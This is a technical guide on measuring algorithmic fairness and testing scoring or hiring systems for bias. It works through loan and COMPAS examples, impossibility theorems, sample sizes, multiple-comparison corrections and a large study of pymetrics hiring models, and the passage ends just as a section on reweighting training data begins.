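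| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (would repay) | 60% | 40% |
| True positive rate (repayers approved) | 480 of 600, 80% | 320 of 400, 80% |
| False positive rate (defaulters approved) | 80 of 400, 20% | 120 of 600, 20% |
| Selection rate | 560 of 1,000, 56% | 440 of 1,000, 44% |
| Precision (approved applicants who repay) | 480 of 560, 85.7% | 320 of 440, 72.7% |

Applicants who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in either group. But the impact ratio is 44/56, or 0.786, just below the four-fifths threshold, and approved borrowers from B are nearly twice as likely to default as those from A. Whether the model is biased depends on which measure in the table should be equal across the two groups.

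### Measures that compare groups

In the formulas, $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the lender approves the applicant, $Y=1$ that the applicant would repay, and $G$ is the applicant's group.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

Demographic parity holds that groups should receive loans, jobs or places in proportion to how many of their members apply. It protects everyone in the less favoured group who applies, including those whose records make them look like worse risks than they are. The four-fifths rule is a loose version of this measure, and the lender fails both.

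*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in group A and almost at random in group B, which can happen by accident if the lender has little data on B. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect model when repayment rates differ between groups. A lender that could foresee every repayment would approve 60% of A and 40% of B, for an impact ratio of 0.67, which is worse than the flawed model's ratio in the table.

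They propose equal opportunity instead, which requires equal true positive rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

Here the idea is that people who would keep their side of the bargain deserve the same chance, whatever their group. It protects creditworthy applicants whom the lender might turn away, and ignores what happens to the others. Equalized odds is stricter and requires equal false positive rates as well:

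$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

The extra condition matters most when being selected is a penalty, because false positives then penalise innocent people. The lender passes both tests, as would a perfectly accurate model. Hardt and colleagues therefore argue that these measures encourage organisations to get better data on the groups their models predict least accurately.

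Predictive parity requires equal precision:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=B)$$

This measure is based on the idea that a decision should mean the same thing whoever receives it. It protects the people who rely on the decision, such as the lender's investors, and borrowers who would be harmed by a loan they cannot repay. The lender fails this test by 13 percentage points.

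Calibration applies the same idea to the score $S$ instead of the final decision:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=B) \quad \text{for every score } s$$

A stricter version also requires the share to match the score, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that anyone who uses an uncalibrated score has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is miscalibrated by sex, and a judge who trusted its score would be too harsh on women. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) found that women who scored seven out of ten reoffended less than half the time, compared with more than 60% of the time for men with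 the same score.

A score can be calibrated in both groups and still give unequal precision. Suppose the lender approves 100 people in each group, all of whom score either 0.9 or 0.7. If 80 people in A score 0.9 and 20 score 0.7, about 86 will repay. If 20 people in B score 0.9 and 80 score 0.7, about 74 will repay. Precision is then about 86% in A and 74% in B, even though people with the same score are equally likely to repay in either group.

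### Measures that compare individuals

A lender can satisfy all of these measures on average and still treat one applicant absurdly. Individual fairness therefore requires similar people to get similar treatment. For any two applicants $x$ and $x'$,

$$D\big(M(x), M(x')\big) \le d(x, x')$$

where $d$ is how much the applicants differ in ways that matter for the loan, and $D$ is how much the model $M$ makes their chances differ. The trouble is that somebody has to define $d$. Two applicants may have the same income and debts, but one stopped work for three years to care for a parent, and people will disagree about whether that makes them different. Luo and colleagues give this difficulty as a reason why the measure is uncommon in high-stakes uses such as hiring.

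Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. It addresses the concern of an applicant who suspects they were refused a loan because of their group. The simplest test changes only the protected attribute in the applicant's file, but a model that doesn't use the attribute as an input passes automatically. A fuller test also changes whatever the attribute would have influenced, such as income or postcode. This requires a causal model of the attribute's effects, which data alone cannot confirm.

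### Why the group measures conflict

The lender could not have passed every test by trying harder. A group's selection rate is $p \times TPR + (1-p) \times FPR$, where $p$ is its base rate and $TPR$ and $FPR$ are its true and false positive rates. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, their selection rates differ by

$$(p_A - p_B)(TPR - FPR) = 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$$

which is the 12-point gap in the table. While the base rates differ, the lender can close this gap and keep equalized odds only by making the two rates equal. It would then approve defaulters as readily as repayers, and the model would be useless.

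Precision conflicts with the error rates in a similar way, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed. Out of $N$ applicants in a group, the lender approves $TPR \times p \times N$ repayers and $FPR \times (1-p) \times N$ defaulters. Precision, written $PPV$, is the repayers' share of the approved applicants, so the number of approved defaulters per approved repayer is $(1-PPV)/PPV$. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal gives

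$$\frac{FPR \times (1-p)}{TPR \times p} = \frac{1-PPV}{PPV}$$

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

For group A this is 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8, or 20%, as in the table. Suppose the lender wants B's approvals to be as precise as A's while still approving 80% of B's repayers. B's false positive rate would have to be 0.667 × 1/6 × 0.8, or 8.9%. The lender could then approve only about 53 of B's 600 defaulters instead of 120, and a defaulter in A would be more than twice as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in B.

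The lender would also need a model that distinguishes repayers from defaulters much better in B than in A. With its current model, the obvious way to raise precision in B is to require a higher score there, but that would deny loans to some of the 320 repayers it now approves.

### COMPAS and the impossibility theorem

Researchers on educational and employment tests ran into these conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s, but the modern debate began with COMPAS. In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica analysed the tool's scores in Broward County, Florida. It compared false positive rates and reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, as measured by precision.

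Both had correct numbers. In the records Chouldechova used, 51% of the 3,696 Black defendants and 39% of the 2,454 white defendants reoffended within two years. With base rates that far apart, a tool with equal precision for both groups must have unequal error rates. She calculated that COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend in order to lower their false positive rate to that of white defendants while keeping precision equal. Allowing precision to differ between the groups makes many more combinations of error rates possible, and she thinks this may be better in some cases.

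Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about scores. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in the strict sense in both groups.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof is short in the form that Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give it. If a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals the group's base rate. Let $x$ be the average score of repayers and $y$ that of defaulters, the same in both groups. Then $p = px + (1-p)y$ in each group, and subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

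$$p_A - p_B = (p_A - p_B)(x - y)$$

If the base rates differ, $x - y$ must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every repayer must score 1 and every defaulter 0. This holds however the scores are produced, so a judge or loan officer who estimates risks by hand faces the same limit.

Smola and Smola also prove that a system can pass any finite list of fairness measures and still fail another if the two groups' data differ at all. They count every difference between groups as potential unfairness, including harmless ones, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. It is still a good reason not to call a system fair just because it has passed a list of tests.

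### How close a system can come

The theorems are about exact equality, which hardly anyone needs. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that approximately meeting all three fairness conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, but left open how close these must be. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and precision to differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups. They found many workable combinations when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by 20.

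They then took 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets and split the people by attributes such as sex, race or parents' education, giving 32 cases. For each case, they searched for a list of people to select that would keep all three measures within a small tolerance, with precision of at most 70%. Such a list existed in all but three cases. One of the three was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. A US commuting dataset had a slightly wider gap in base rates between racial groups, but the rates were nearer to 50%, and they found lists covering anywhere from 5% to 55% of the people.

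The search used the true outcomes, which a real model doesn't have, so a team may learn that a suitable list exists and still be unable to produce it from the inputs. The limits can be tight, as in the lender example. If A's results are fixed and the tolerance is 5 points, B can have at best a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 15%. B's precision would then be 79.1%, still 6.6 points below A's.

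Better prediction eases the conflict, and Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out by how much. They add up a model's differences in calibration and in average scores, weighting each difference by how many people it affects and how evenly the groups mix there. For a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated overall, the sum always equals

$$\text{mean squared error} \times \big[P(G=A \mid Y=1) - P(G=A \mid Y=0)\big]$$

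They call this the total unfairness budget. In the loan example, 80% of approved applicants would repay and 20% of rejected ones would, which gives a mean squared error of 0.16. Group A makes up 60% of the repayers and 40% of the defaulters, so the budget is 0.16 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.032. The lender's error rates are the same for both groups, so the whole budget appears as differences between A and B in the repayment rates of approved and rejected applicants. If the model improved to a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, the budget would fall to 0.018, and the gap in precision (the repayment rate among approved applicants) would fall from 13 percentage points to 7.4.

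An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged therefore only moves unfairness from one measure to another. When Elzayn and Goldin tried methods from two common fairness toolkits on the COMPAS data, those that improved one measure tended to worsen another, and the total grew because the predictions became less accurate. They acknowledge that differences in opposite directions cancel out, so a small total can hide two large gaps.

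### The objection that groups really differ

Corbett-Davies and Goel think the lender should estimate each applicant's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody, rather than aim for equal selection rates or equal error rates. The threshold should depend on the costs of the errors. If a repaid loan earns €1,000 and a default loses €2,000, lending is profitable on average whenever the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. With any other threshold, the lender would reject applicants it could expect to profit from or accept applicants it could expect to lose money on.

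Under such a rule, error rates will usually differ between groups. Suppose group A has many people with a 70% chance of repaying and group B has hardly any. The lender approves them all and three in ten default, which raises A's false positive rate even though the lender applied the same standard to everyone. Economists call this infra-marginality, because error rates include people far from the threshold, while discrimination shows in how the lender treats people close to it.

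Forcing false positive rates to be equal can also do harm. In Broward County, the police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a court that detains anyone with a risk above 25%. The least harmful way for it to equalise false positive rates would be to detain white defendants with a risk above 17% and Black defendants with a risk above 31%. The court could also equalise the rates by making its predictions for Black defendants worse. When the researchers made those predictions less accurate until the rates matched, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The court would then be detaining some Black defendants largely by chance.

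This is a strong argument against equalizing error rates by whatever means, but a weaker one for ignoring them. A single threshold is only as fair as the score it is applied to. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the score is calibrated, but the bank can still refuse nearly all creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. Comparing true positive rates would reveal this.

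Unequal error rates also have unequal consequences, whatever their cause. Chouldechova considered a policy under which high-risk defendants get the maximum sentence and others the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average extra punishment for one group is the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. Even after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and current charge, a Black defendant who did not reoffend had 1.72 times the odds of a high-risk COMPAS rating compared with a white defendant who did not reoffend. An engineer who finds such a gap should look for its cause first. A likely cause is that the model lacks information about the group that fares worse.

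### Biased labels

Equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all compare the model with recorded outcomes, so any bias in the records also biases these measures. Suppose that the lender's branches are quicker to record late payers as defaulters in B's neighbourhoods, and that 100 of B's 600 recorded defaulters would in fact repay. The model has learned from the same records and rejects all 100. According to the records, B's true positive rate is still 80% and the lender satisfies equalized odds, but it approves only 320 of the 500 people in B who would repay, or 64%.

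COMPAS may have the same weakness as the health-care algorithm that looked fair on cost, because its data record arrests, not offences. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some defendants counted as false positives may have reoffended without being caught. If the police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the base rates of 51% and 39% are wrong, and so is every comparison that uses them.

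The best argument for demographic parity is that it ignores recorded outcomes, so bias in those outcomes does not affect it. When the label is a past manager's opinion, unequal base rates may themselves be the result of bias, and a measure that takes them as given will not detect it. But equal selection rates do not show that the lender or employer picked the right people. Conditional statistical parity compares selection rates only among people with similar legitimate qualifications, such as the same licence and years of experience. It is useful if the qualifications themselves are not the product of discrimination.

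Correcting the records so that the base rates match can leave a disparity that the usual measures miss. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then seemed to show parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from audit studies. A team that doubts its labels needs evidence from another source. If none exists, the team can at least choose an outcome that is harder to distort, such as arrests for violent crimes instead of minor ones.

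### How to choose

The team can start from its notes on what each error does to people. The true positive rate matters most if the worst error is missing someone, and the false positive rate matters most if it is selecting someone wrongly. When a doctor or judge sees the score and makes the decision, calibration matters most, because the score has to mean the same thing for every patient or defendant.

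Engineers should also consider how far to trust the labels. If they would not defend the labels to the people those labels describe, they should not rely on a fairness measure that treats the labels as true.

| Situation | Main measure | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Selection is a benefit and the labels are sound | True positive rate | Selection rate and precision |
| Selection is a penalty or an investigation | False positive rate | Precision |
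| A person interprets the score | Calibration | True and false positive rates |
| The labels record past human judgements | Selection rate, overall and among similarly qualified people | True positive rate on any better label |

The law can make a measure necessary, but it seldom settles which measure of fairness to choose. An employer in the United States needs to measure selection rates, whatever else it measures, because it can face disparate-impact claims. Using a separate threshold for each race to even out those rates can be disparate treatment. Article 10 of the European AI Act requires providers to look for bias but does not name a measure.

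People affected by the system should have a say before the team settles on a measure. Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise to judge a credit-rating model as if they were in charge. The participants wanted to protect people on far more grounds than the law does and chose different measures for different attributes. They also set stricter limits than the usual impact ratio of at least 0.8 or gap of at most 10 points. The sample is too small to establish what the public wants, but the study shows that people without training can make these choices.

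People's views also depend on why they think a gap exists. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an imaginary system for detecting cancer in two racial groups. Participants preferred a system that was equally accurate for both groups when they learned that separate models for each group worked equally well, or when they had no information about those models. When they learned that the separate models differed in accuracy, they tended to find it fairer to keep the difference. The paper's abstract and introduction give conflicting accounts of how unequal amounts of training data affected these judgements. Many of the participants came from engineering and data science circles, and patients might well answer differently.

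People involved in a decision can also disagree about what is fair. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, found that ideas of fairness sometimes conflicted among the 40 job seekers, recruiters, employers and agency staff they interviewed around a Danish recruitment agency. In the survey used to recruit the job seekers, 74 of 246 people reported unfair treatment while looking for work. They most often blamed their age, so a team that tests only for bias by sex and race would miss their most common complaint.

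The team should decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable and whether to measure it as a difference or a ratio. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the two measures can identify different groups as the worst treated. If a lender approves 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is one point and the ratio is 0.5. If it approves 60% and 45%, the difference is 15 points and the ratio is 0.75. For rare outcomes, the difference can make a serious disparity look trivial. The team should also run a statistical test before drawing any conclusion, because small groups can show large gaps by chance.

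The lender in the example might reasonably choose equal opportunity with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, because its worst error is to refuse someone who would repay. It would record that it expects an impact ratio below 0.8 and lower precision in group B as long as the base rates are 60% and 40%, and that someone has to explain why the base rates are so far apart. It would also record its main doubt, that the true positive rate depends on estimates of whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

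## Testing a system that scores or selects people

A test for bias starts with a written plan that fixes the groups, the measure and the threshold before anyone sees results. The lender in the loan example, which chose equal true positive rates, might write:

- Compare applicants by sex, by age band, and by both together, using what they told the bank.
- Test the version that will go live, at the threshold that loan officers will use, separately for each type of loan.
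- Count a gap of more than 5 points as a failure, and give a margin of error for every gap.
- List any group with fewer than 100 repayers as untested.
- Correct for the number of comparisons.
- Name the person who decides what happens after a failure.

For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people on four AI projects at a large South American software company. They found that testing for bias was mostly ad hoc, and that the teams lacked time, suitable tools and clear metrics. The interviews covered only one company, so they don't show how common these problems are.

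### How many people a test needs

Suppose a team measures a true positive rate $p$ on $n$ people who have the outcome. The 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the system selects 24 of 30 qualified people, its true positive rate is 80%, give or take 14 points, so the real figure could plausibly be as low as 66% or as high as 94%. If it selects 320 of 400, the rate is the same but the margin is about 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The formula for this margin is unreliable for very small groups and for rates close to 0 or 100%, where an exact binomial interval is safer.

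Only qualified people count towards $n$, so 100 applicants may supply just 30.

A gap between two groups is less certain than either group's rate. With 600 repayers in group A and 400 in group B, the lender's margin of error on the gap is about 5 points, which is also the largest gap it tolerates. A measured gap of zero would therefore not rule out a real gap of nearly 5 points. In a group of 30 people, finding "no significant gap" is very weak evidence of fairness. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 80% and 75%, the lender would need about 1,100 repayers in each group. If it can't find that many, it can add applications from earlier months or report that the test was too small to settle the question.

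### Four million applications to one vendor

The level at which a team tests can matter as much as the number of people in the test. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained 4.2 million job applications that the hiring software company pymetrics scored for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. A position drew 2,404 applications on average, so an applicant without a recommendation was unlikely to advance.

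Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported no adverse impact when they pooled all applications. The new study found the same with pooled data. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

But the US guidelines behind the rule assess each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test position by position. They counted adverse impact only where a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was also statistically significant. For significance they used a z-test, which divides the gap between two selection rates by the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

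$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If the groups' true selection rates were equal, $z$ would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in twenty. Suppose a system selects 60 of 100 White applicants and 18 of 40 Black applicants for a position. The impact ratio is 0.75, but $z$ is only 1.6, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.1. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, $z$ is 5.1 and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

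The results by position were much worse than the pooled ones.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact after correction for many tests | Share of the group's applications sent to the positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.74% |
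| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% |

If Black applicants to the 82 positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the number is 29,320.

These numbers are incomplete because only 40% of applicants reported their race. The researchers had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people answered, so they expect that they undercounted adverse impact. The counts are probably too low, but the percentages could be off in either direction, because people who answer may differ from people who don't. The data end in 2022 and cover one vendor's games, which may have little in common with software that reads CVs. The sample is also international, with London the most common city, so US law doesn't cover every position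 that failed the US test.

The study also doesn't measure job performance, so it can't show whether the models picked good workers or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. A US court would want to know both before ruling a disparity unlawful.

### How pooling hides a gap

Opposite gaps between groups can cancel each other out when results are averaged across jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. If the two gaps are about the same size, the average shows little or no gap.

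Pooling can also hide gaps that all point the same way. In this invented example, group B does worse in both jobs.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 320 of 800 selected (40%) | 60 of 200 selected (30%) | 0.75 |
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 selected (80%) | 480 of 800 selected (60%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 480 of 1,000 selected (48%) | 540 of 1,000 selected (54%) | above 1 |

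Group B comes out ahead overall only because most of its members applied for the job that accepts more people.

Sarah Bana, who co-wrote *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, told Smith (2026) that cancelling was roughly the pattern the study found. The table of results by race suggests that cancelling only partly explains why the pooled figure passed. Only 4 of the 877 positions had large gaps against White applicants, too few to offset much of the effect of the 82 with large gaps against Black applicants. The average impact ratio for Black applicants across positions was 0.839, lower than the 0.90 from the pooled rates, as one would expect if Black applicants applied more often to positions that recommend many people. The pooled figure probably also passed because most positions had smaller gaps, which diluted the large ones.

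The earlier result was therefore calculated correctly but at the wrong level. Bana added that it drew on far fewer positions. It's harder to explain why the gaps existed, because pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that it had done so during training for the seven models they inspected. One possible explanation is that a model can pass on the sample its maker tested and fail on the people who apply. A vendor's certificate therefore isn't enough for an employer, which should ask for results for its own positions, at its own threshold. Some pymetrics clients sorted applicants into three or five bands instead of two, and a test at 0.5 gives little information about who reached the top band.

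New York City's audit law has the same weakness, since the official worked example appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers.

### Many comparisons and small groups

Testing by position produces false positives. Even with no bias in any of the 772 positions, chance alone would produce dozens of statistically significant gaps in one direction or the other, though some would be too small to fail the four-fifths rule.

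Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which should keep false alarms to at most 5% of the flagged results on average. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 times its rank divided by $m$. The analyst then finds the last p-value that is no bigger than its limit, and flags that one and all those before it. Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the analyst flags the first three. The fourth would have counted as significant in a single test.

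In the pymetrics data, the correction cut the count for Black applicants from 136 positions to 82. The right number depends on the use. A vendor looking for models to repair should start with the 82. An agency that investigates one employer over one job has run only one test, and the researchers note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement.

Testing combinations of attributes adds more comparisons. Two sexes, five racial groups and three age bands make 30 groups, and a test set of 3,000 people would have 100 in each only if the groups were equal in size. A team should choose the combinations in advance, starting with those where it has reason to expect problems.

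Testing combinations of race and sex can reveal adverse impact that separate tests miss. The pymetrics models had adverse impact on women in only 1.75% of positions. But 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, compared with 25.87% for Black applicants as a whole.

That jump is partly a result of the method. The models recommended 53% of Black women and 52% of Black men, almost the same as for Black applicants overall. But the test compares each group with the one selected at the highest rate, and that rate will usually be higher among many small groups than among a few large ones, sometimes by luck. The finding that Black women often faced adverse impact still stands, but the comparison with 25.87% exaggerates how much being a woman added to it. Naming one large comparison group in the plan avoids the problem.

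### Rejection by every employer

A vendor that serves many employers can also reject the same person many times. Applicants could play the pymetrics games only once every 330 days, so one poor result could affect every application to employers that used the games for most of a year. The study found 42 models in use at more than one company, and an applicant to two companies that shared a model got the same score at both.

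Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions were independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would get none. The observed rates were also well above the researchers' more careful baseline, which used each position's own rejection rate. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, but that is only about 20 of 522 people.

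Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected by every company was about what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess in their own data may therefore be a feature of centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the invented applicants were designed to be about equally attractive, which left employers little to agree on. Real applicants differ in quality, so recruiters working independently would still tend to reject the same weak candidates. Without a measure of applicants' quality, nobody can say how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor.

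The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, but people don't apply everywhere. When the simulation limited applicants to positions that similar applicants had chosen, they each had to apply to 25 before the share with no recommendation fell below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that sharing a hiring algorithm leaves more people without work. If 90 firms each hire a different one of 100 candidates, 10 people are left without a job whether the firms share an algorithm or use 90 different ones. Under a shared ranking, the first firm's runner-up becomes the second firm's top candidate. In their view, getting past the first screen is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

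This is a good reply to the claim that a shared algorithm raises unemployment. It is weaker when an applicant's score is wrong, because a second, different algorithm might have corrected the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan partly accept this, agreeing that several algorithms together usually hold more information than one of equal quality. They also note that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when there is only one algorithm to examine. But someone has to examine it, and because each employer sees only its own applicants, usually only the vendor can count the people its models reject everywhere.

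### The dispute over the four-fifths rule

The threshold of 0.8 is a convention, and it can mislead when samples are very small or very large. If 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women pass a test, the ratio is 0.75, and one more woman passing would make it 1. In a very large sample, a ratio of 0.85 meets the threshold even though the gap is not due to chance. The result also depends on whether you count passes or failures. If 99% of one group and 96% of another pass a background check, the impact ratio is 0.97, yet people in the second group are four times as likely to fail. A significance test helps with the small-sample problem but not with the other two.

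Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact must do a validation study to show that the process is related to the job. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one common type of study and considers this far more than the law requires. It adds that employers often have to analyse their results by race just to learn whether they need such a study.

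The same opinion still allows statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination, and it does not address claims about age. It requires workers to prove that a specific practice caused a disparity. A pooled ratio is poor evidence of that, but a test of one model for one position comes much closer to proving it. An employer that rejects the four-fifths rule could still use the counts needed to apply it.

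The guidelines remain in place for private employers for now, but the federal personnel office has dropped them from its own hiring rules, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action on the main part of the guidelines for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

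A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records of how selection procedures affect each group. This may matter more to engineers than what happens to the 0.8 threshold, because these tests need data on race and sex. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) explains that this duty and the annual workforce reports, which the EEOC also wants to abolish, have been employers' legal basis for collecting that data.

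### How testing many versions can produce a pass

Suppose a model's true selection rates are 60% for group A and 42% for group B, a ratio of 0.70. In a test with 100 people from each group, there is about a 17% chance that the measured ratio will be 0.8 or higher by luck. If a team builds ten equally biased versions and tests each on new people, there is about an 85% chance that at least one will reach 0.8. If the team releases that version and reports only its result, the reported numbers will be correct even though the system is as biased as before. Testing all ten versions on the same people lowers the chance of this somewhat, because their results will be similar, but doesn't eliminate it.

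The same problem arises when a team tries several versions of the analysis. It can use another quarter's data, merge two small groups or move the threshold slightly, often without meaning to deceive anyone. People tend to look hard for errors in a test that failed and accept one that passed.

A team that wants a less discriminatory model has to try many. It should choose among them using one set of data, then test the chosen model once on people whose data wasn't used to choose it. The lucky version above would then be back to a 17% chance of passing, and a larger final test would lower that further. The team should also record how many versions it tried, including the ones that failed.

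### Tracing the cause of a gap

If a gap remains after these checks, the team looks for its cause before changing the model. It first rules out mundane explanations, such as a form that fails on older phones and leaves one group with more blank answers. It then compares the full range of scores in each group. If the scores differ only near the threshold, the choice of threshold may be most of the problem. If they differ across the whole range, the inputs or the label are more likely causes.

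To test the inputs, the team removes them in groups, as in the search for proxies, but retrains the scoring model and records how the gap and accuracy change. With pymetrics, that would mean leaving out one game at a time. In one game, people try to inflate balloons without bursting them, as a measure of their appetite for risk. Bana told Smith that a friend had pointed out how different risk looks to someone at the poverty line. She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She also mentions the label, because the models learn from each firm's current employees, who may not be very diverse.

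The study has no causal evidence for either explanation, but a vendor could get some by retraining a model on a different set of successful employees while keeping the games the same. If the gap shrinks, the choice of employees was at least part of the cause. If the gap hardly changes no matter which set of employees the vendor uses, the games are the more likely cause.

Knowing what causes the gap isn't enough to judge whether it is justified, because that depends on how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. An employer can find out as a lender can, by letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage, and Bana advises doing so regularly because the work changes. If the people the model would have rejected do the job as well as the others, the employer has no good reason to keep using the model. If they do clearly worse in every group, the employer has evidence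 that the screening is related to the job, though another model might still screen applicants with a smaller gap.

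## Reducing bias in a scoring system

A team that knows what causes a gap should try to remove that cause before compensating for the gap. The lender in the loan example approves 56% of applicants from group A and 44% from group B, and makes the right decision for 80% of each group. Suppose its managers have looked into the 12-point gap and decided it is too large.

### Remedies that need no algorithm

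Engineers should check the label first, because every method described below assumes it is correct. The maker of the health-care algorithm changed only the label and reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. The lender might find that some branches record a default after 30 days without payment and others after 90. It could then relabel all borrowers by one rule and retrain the model.

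More data helps if the model has seen too few people from group B or if its inputs describe them badly. To find out which problem it has, the team can train the model on a quarter, then half, then all of its data on B. If accuracy for B is still rising at the end, data on more applicants from B will probably help. If accuracy levelled off early, the team needs different inputs, such as rent payments for people who have never had a mortgage. The variety of the data can matter as much as the amount. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that randomly altering the training pictures for image models, a technique not designed to reduce bias, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets.

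The lender can also limit the model's role, for example by approving applicants with high scores immediately and sending everyone else to a loan officer, so that no one is denied a loan because of the score alone. This takes staff time, and loan officers have biases too. A vendor like pymetrics could withdraw the models that failed their tests and keep the rest.

### Reweighting the training data

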